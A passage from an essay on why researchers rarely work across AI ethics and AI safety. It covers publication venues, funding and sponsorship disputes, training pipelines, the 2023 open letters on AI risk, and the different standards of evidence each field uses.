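On the safety route, Ana posts a preprint and a summary on LessWrong in one afternoon. Comments can arrive that evening, and the Alignment Forum's moderators decide within three days whether to accept the post. Readers there would probably ask whether the effect grows with model size and whether a second model could catch the errors. They would want the experiment first, and she might reduce the interviews to an anecdote. Other researchers could be building on her code within weeks, but nobody would have had to check her statistics, and a university hiring committee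 would usually give the post little credit.

To get that credit, Ana could send the work to NeurIPS, but not while FAccT is considering it, because FAccT bars papers under review at another conference. Her easiest solution is to split it and send the interviews to FAccT and the experiment to NeurIPS. Each half is easier to publish than the whole, but neither connects the tenants' experience with the flaw in the training. Anyone who later counted papers would find one in ethics and one in safety, and might conclude that two people had written them for separate reasons.

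### FAccT and Google's money

Who employs a researcher can matter as much as what they study. In March 2021 FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship, three months after Gebru left the company and shortly after it dismissed Mitchell. Gebru had co-founded the conference, and Mitchell was one of its programme chairs. Michael Ekstrand, who helped to run sponsorship, said the executive committee had decided that taking Google's money that year would not be in the community's best interests, according to VentureBeat's *AI ethics research conference suspends Google sponsorship*.

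The committee's suspension was narrow, applying only to the 2021 conference, and DeepMind, which shares a parent company with Google, was also a sponsor. FAccT did not shut out Google's researchers either, since one was a programme chair in 2026 and another is a programme chair for 2027.

Some members thought FAccT had done too little about corporate influence. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) criticised a 2021 conference paper in which academics audited the hiring software of the company Pymetrics. Pymetrics had paid for the audit, agreed its scope with the academics, and employed four of the paper's eight authors. Young and colleagues wanted stronger rules on conflicts of interest and more room for activists. They had good reason to ask for these changes, but distrust of company money especially affects people who work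 across AI ethics and AI safety, because so many of them have worked for DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Fellowships, supervisors and job titles

Training often determines a person's field before they publish anything. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical path. A computer science student who worries about the ethics of technology joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and then finds online forums about the future of AI. The student decides on a career in reducing AI's risks and joins a company that builds language models. By then the same community has influenced the student's reading, friendships and choice of employer.

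Ahmed and her co-authors call AI safety an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They found that four activities hold it together: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. These activities reinforce one another. For example, someone might learn of a prize on a forum, turn their entry into a paper and get a job because of it.

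The study helps explain how someone with a general interest in the ethics of AI could become a safety researcher without ever considering fairness research. It doesn't show that AI safety is unusual in this, because the researchers deliberately excluded AI ethics, which has its own reading lists and mentors. They published the study in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* whose editors were openly critical of the industry. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), the editors argue that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what can appear in mainstream computer science publications.

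Fellowships have since become a main way into safety. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose about twentyfold over three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to enter as Harvard. Donors close to effective altruism pay for much of this training. Personal contacts also matter. Alex Altair, who recently vetted applicants for a small research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew. A recruiter in this position can overlook fairness researchers without having anything against them, because he is less likely to have met any.

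Doctoral students depend on one supervisor for money, advice and references. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in AI ethics, safety and related areas in 2026 and interviewed 17. They asked what stopped people from doing research with human subjects, not whether people felt pressure to choose a field. One student wanted to study the social side of AI, but their supervisor cared about benchmarks and building AGI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" and make the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

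Another interviewee, a woman in a highly theoretical group, avoided human studies for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "'woman' research". A third had mentors who opposed working with human subjects at all. Both interviewees described real pressure over research methods. The first student's conflict was with mainstream AI research and could have arisen just as easily for someone interested only in safety.

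Others reported better experiences. Two interviewees said their laboratories funded them adequately, and three said their institutions supported work across disciplines. Dorian Peters similarly praised Cambridge's centre, though she was not a student looking for a job.

The survey results also suggest that, for most people, disapproval is a smaller problem than lack of time or funding. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), respondents gave lack of time an average of 2.6 and lack of funding 2.3. Worries about publication averaged 1.0 and worries about their careers 0.93. But Bo and her colleagues recruited mainly from attendees of the IASEAI conference, which brings ethics and safety researchers together. People who had given up on combining the fields, or had left research, were unlikely to be there.

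Of the 93 respondents, 77 identified with more than one research area. The areas were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative research, so the figure doesn't measure how many people worked across AI ethics and AI safety. An engineer who also writes about safety policy would count among the 77, even if she had never thought about discrimination.

Tenure, the permanent post that American academics usually apply for after several years, also makes it harder to work across fields. A computer scientist needs papers in conference proceedings, while a philosopher or lawyer needs journal articles. FAccT partly solves this by letting authors present a paper but publish only the abstract, so they can still send the full text to a journal. A researcher who also wants a reputation in AI safety has to spend time writing for forums and preprint servers, which a tenure committee may not reward.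 Stuart Russell was already a senior professor when he founded his centre at Berkeley, so he risked much less than a new lecturer would have.

Companies sort researchers by job title and team name. Google had an Ethical AI team and OpenAI has a head of safety, and applicants can tell from these names which kind of publication record will help. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team is an exception, since its name refers to neither field. But names are an unreliable guide to what people do. DeepMind's researchers switched from the term "ethics" to "safety" while keeping much the same list of harms.

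### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk, Stuart Russell and the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the signatories. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots" to support its claim that AI poses profound risks.

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, the paper's listed authors, replied to the letter within days. They agreed with some of its proposals, such as watermarks to identify AI-generated media. But they objected that it was mostly about imagined future machines and overlooked the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the growing power of a few companies. They argued that people and companies cause the harm, and that regulators should hold them accountable.

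Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan responded that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it and use it to gain wealth and power.

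The critics worried mainly about attention. Lawmakers can deal with only a few AI problems in a year, and if they focus on superintelligence, biased welfare software stays in use. Executives who warn of a distant catastrophe can also look responsible without changing anything they sell. The people harmed in the meantime are often poor or belong to minorities, and have little chance of being heard.

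Safety researchers replied that extinction would kill those people too, and that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. They argued that if very capable systems might arrive within years, a government that waited for visible harm would act too late. They could also point out that many countries already had laws against discrimination, however poorly enforced, but hardly any had rules about losing control of an AI system. On this view, even a small chance of extinction deserved more attention than it was getting.

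Much of the disagreement is about how likely extinction is and how soon it could happen, which no experiment can settle. It is easier to test the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's immediate harms. In "Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms" (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed different headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more in any case. This is good evidence against the simplest form of that claim, but it is little evidence about parliamentary time or research grants, where one subject can displace another whatever the public thinks.

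The letters showed publicly where a researcher stood, which a list of publications does not do. Ethics colleagues might see someone who signed as an ally of the companies, and safety colleagues might see someone who refused as complacent. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that hostile exchanges leave little room for mixed or uncertain views and put off newcomers, though they did not measure how many. They also think confrontation can be useful when it exposes hidden assumptions, such as those about whose evidence counts.

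Academics were suspicious of AI safety before the letters. Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics considered research on existential risk "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compared their wariness to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. There was prejudice in the other direction too. One of Bo's interviewees thought safety researchers undervalued work from traditional universities.

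Researchers still worked together despite the disputes. Mitchell, who had signed the reply to the pause letter, and Anthropic's Deep Ganguli both co-authored the 2025 paper on evaluation science, agreeing that AI companies needed better tests even if they disagreed about extinction.

### Different standards of evidence

There is also a reasonable argument that the two fields should stay specialised, because they need different kinds of evidence and might lose one kind if they merged. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that most AI researchers try to show what a system can do, while alignment researchers have to show what it will never do. A 99.9% success rate is excellent for most purposes, but if a system could cause a catastrophe, the remaining 0.1% matters most.

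Suppose testers put 1,000 questions to a chatbot and get no dangerous answers. If *p* is the true rate of dangerous answers, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.3%, so the testers can't confidently rule out a rate that high. At that rate, a million conversations a day would produce 3,000 dangerous answers.

A fairness researcher could divide the same 1,000 questions equally between two groups of users. If the chatbot erred 5% of the time for one group and 10% for the other, the difference would be too large to blame on chance. She could then interview some of the people who got wrong answers to find out how the errors affected them. One of Bo's interviewees defended such small studies by saying "you can still learn a lot from 10 people". A technical researcher in the same study suspected that qualitative evidence was easier to manipulate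 than numbers. If reviewers with that view controlled a merged field, Ana's interviews might never be published.

But separation has not given safety researchers the strict standards that Navaie wants. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, he found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none of the ten cited an independent check of its main claim. He was the only judge, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%, though even that would be low for a field concerned with catastrophe.

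A closed community may also miss mistakes of its own that outsiders are well placed to catch. A paper described in Transformer compares research on "scheming" AI with studies of ape language from 50 years ago, when enthusiastic researchers saw more in the animals' behaviour than was there. Language researchers have complained that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods.

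The standards also overlap more than the defence suggests. *Gender Shades* was influential because Buolamwini and Gebru did not settle for a good average and looked at the people a product served worst, which is close to the reasoning Navaie recommends. The standard of evidence should depend on the claim, and one paper can make claims that need different standards. Ana needs interviews to show what happened to the tenants and a controlled experiment to show why, so she needs reviewers who can judge both.

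Such a paper can now be submitted to more venues, including the IASEAI conference and the special track on alignment that AAAI (2025) created for its January 2026 meeting. The track's listed topics ranged from superintelligence to participation by affected communities. But a shared venue does not guarantee equal standing. One of Bo's interviewees said of IASEAI that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another thought that the conference's attempts to connect the fields had not quite worked that year.
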